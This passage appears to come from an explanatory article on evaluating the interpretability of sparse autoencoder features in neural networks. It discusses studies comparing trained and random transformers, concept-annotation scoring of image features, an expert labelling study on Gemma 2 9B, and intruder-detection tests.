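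The cues make the absolute level of a score hard to interpret. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is impressive compared with 0.5, but not with 0.98. Chen recommends publishing the best label-free rule beside every score and marking inactive snippets in the same pattern as active ones, though he hasn't yet built such a test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives another reason not to compare scores from different studies. According to Chen's summary, the choice of texts and the random draw of examples affect scores more than the SAE's design does, and also change which features score highest.

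### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even if the judge uses the label and the label is right, the score may not show that researchers have found anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

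For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions scored about the same. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues also tested a version of the trained model in which they replaced the input for each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so that "dog" had a different input each time. Its scores fell almost to chance, as they should.

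The control helps explain the result. A random network can't know anything about dogs, but it does turn the same word into similar numbers each time, and an SAE can pick that up. Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature concentrates on particular words with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t (the base of the logarithm only sets the scale). A feature that fires only on "Tom" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. Features of the random networks tended to have low entropy in every layer. In the trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features responded to broader ideas.

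"The word Tom" can be an accurate label for a feature of a random network, and such a label should pass a test. But a average of these scores is not evidence that an SAE has uncovered what the model learned. Heap and colleagues also call the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing the results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

For images, researchers can compare features with what people have already marked in photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses photographs of birds, with annotations such as the pattern on the belly, and everyday scenes with annotated objects. For each annotation, a program looks for up to three features that together fire on the same photographs. It scores the match by

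$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which for "dog" and "poodle face" would be 0.50 and 0.46. The paper also describes pairs of images in which an image generator has changed one thing, for instance a plain belly to a striped one. If the matched features really respond to stripes, they should switch on in the edited image.

This test used trained networks and compared trained SAEs with untrained ones. Both new scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs, and the score from edited images fell almost to zero. Some older measures were much worse at separating the two groups. One, which rates how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed. Another, which rates whether similar images stay close together, was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

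The edited images also showed that some matches were coincidences. With one type of SAE trained on the birds, matches improved as the dictionary grew to about 2,000 features, but the score from edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. In a larger dictionary, it is more likely that some feature will fire on the right photographs for the wrong reason. Like Network Dissection, though, the method can only identify features for things people thought to annotate.

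### Finding where a label went wrong

When a label scores badly, the score doesn't show whether the label missed a pattern or the feature had none. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built software that helps people find out. They applied it to 16,384 SAE features of Google's model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating snippets, labels from three language models, and three automatic scores for each label. Three researchers who knew SAEs well spent about two hours each sorting features into five categories:

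| Category | Source of the problem |
|---|---|
| Well explained | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix |
| Missed context | The labels miss a shared topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | The feature fires on snippets with nothing in common |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |

A good label may not be enough to understand a feature. In one pair of features, the first fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second fired on "state". Both labels looked accurate, but only someone who compared the two features would notice that the first had an unexplained exception for "state".

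Each expert inspected around 100 features closely enough to assign a final category, and a program extended their judgments to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of features were well explained and 43 to 46 per cent were noisy. If these estimates are roughly right, better prompts for the labelling models would fix few of the bad labels, because most of the badly labelled features have no pattern to describe.

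To check these judgments, Kim and colleagues compiled reference answers for 233 features and compared them with the experts' categories and with categories based on automatic scores alone. They measured agreement by F₁, averaged across categories. Individual experts got 0.37 to 0.41, only slightly above the 0.36 for automatic scores, but they recognised far more of the noisy features. Experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of these, while the categories based on scores were correct for only 10 per cent and wrongly listed 58 per cent as well explained. The experts' overall results were low mainly because of the features that the program had categorised for them, which scored 0.23 to 0.29. Features that the experts had inspected themselves scored 0.60 to 0.65.

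Those low figures also make the totals for all 16,384 features uncertain, though all three experts found noisy activation the most common failure. The reference answers aren't independent either, because a language model and one of the researchers each labeled the set, and the researcher consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final answers.

The order in which experts looked at the labels and snippets also affected their judgments. One expert read the phrases that the three labels agreed on before reading the snippets. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert searched for it, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later saw that the snippets contained expressions like "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The experts who formed their own idea from the snippets first didn't have this problem.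 Kim and colleagues recommend that software show people the evidence before the label. One expert also wanted to type in new text to see whether the feature fired, but the snippets were fixed.

### Finding the odd one out

If a bad label can hide a good feature, researchers may do better to test the feature without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to the assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit in a short phrase. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what it responds to and tell active examples from inactive ones.

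In one test, a participant sees five short text snippets and has to pick the intruder. Four snippets activate the feature to a similar degree, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Marks show which tokens activate the feature in the four snippets, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. For a feature that fires on dog breeds, the four snippets might have marks on "terrier", "beagle", "poodle" and "spaniel", and the intruder on "however".

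Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and 78 per cent of the time when the four snippets came from the feature's strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. If they guessed whenever they did not recognise the pattern, the correction used earlier for the forced-choice experiments implies that they recognised it in about 56 per cent of trials, since (0.65 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.56.

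Language models can take the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, and the people usually did better than the models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to see. A program that uses much less computation, and only measures how similar the snippets are, had a correlation of 0.48.

A variation tests whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five snippets activate the feature, but one, the intruder, does so much more or less strongly than the others. If the feature were either on or off, a judge could only guess which snippet was the intruder. When the intruder came from the weakest activations and the other four from the strongest, the model Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51 per cent of the time. This is further evidence that the strongest examples can be misleading about what a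 feature means when it activates weakly.

The main result supports the idea that people can understand a feature, at least well enough to sort examples, before anyone has written a label. But as with the example grids, they may have silently named the pattern, or judged by resemblance without knowing a general rule. In some trials, the random marks may also have revealed the intruder. Using texts about wolves and cats as intruders would make the test harder, just as dogs seen from behind make detection harder for the label "dog".

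The intruder test is most informative when the label is tested too. If people find the intruder easily but the label scores badly, the feature has a pattern that the label doesn't describe, so it needs a better label. If people can't find the intruder either, there may be no pattern to label.
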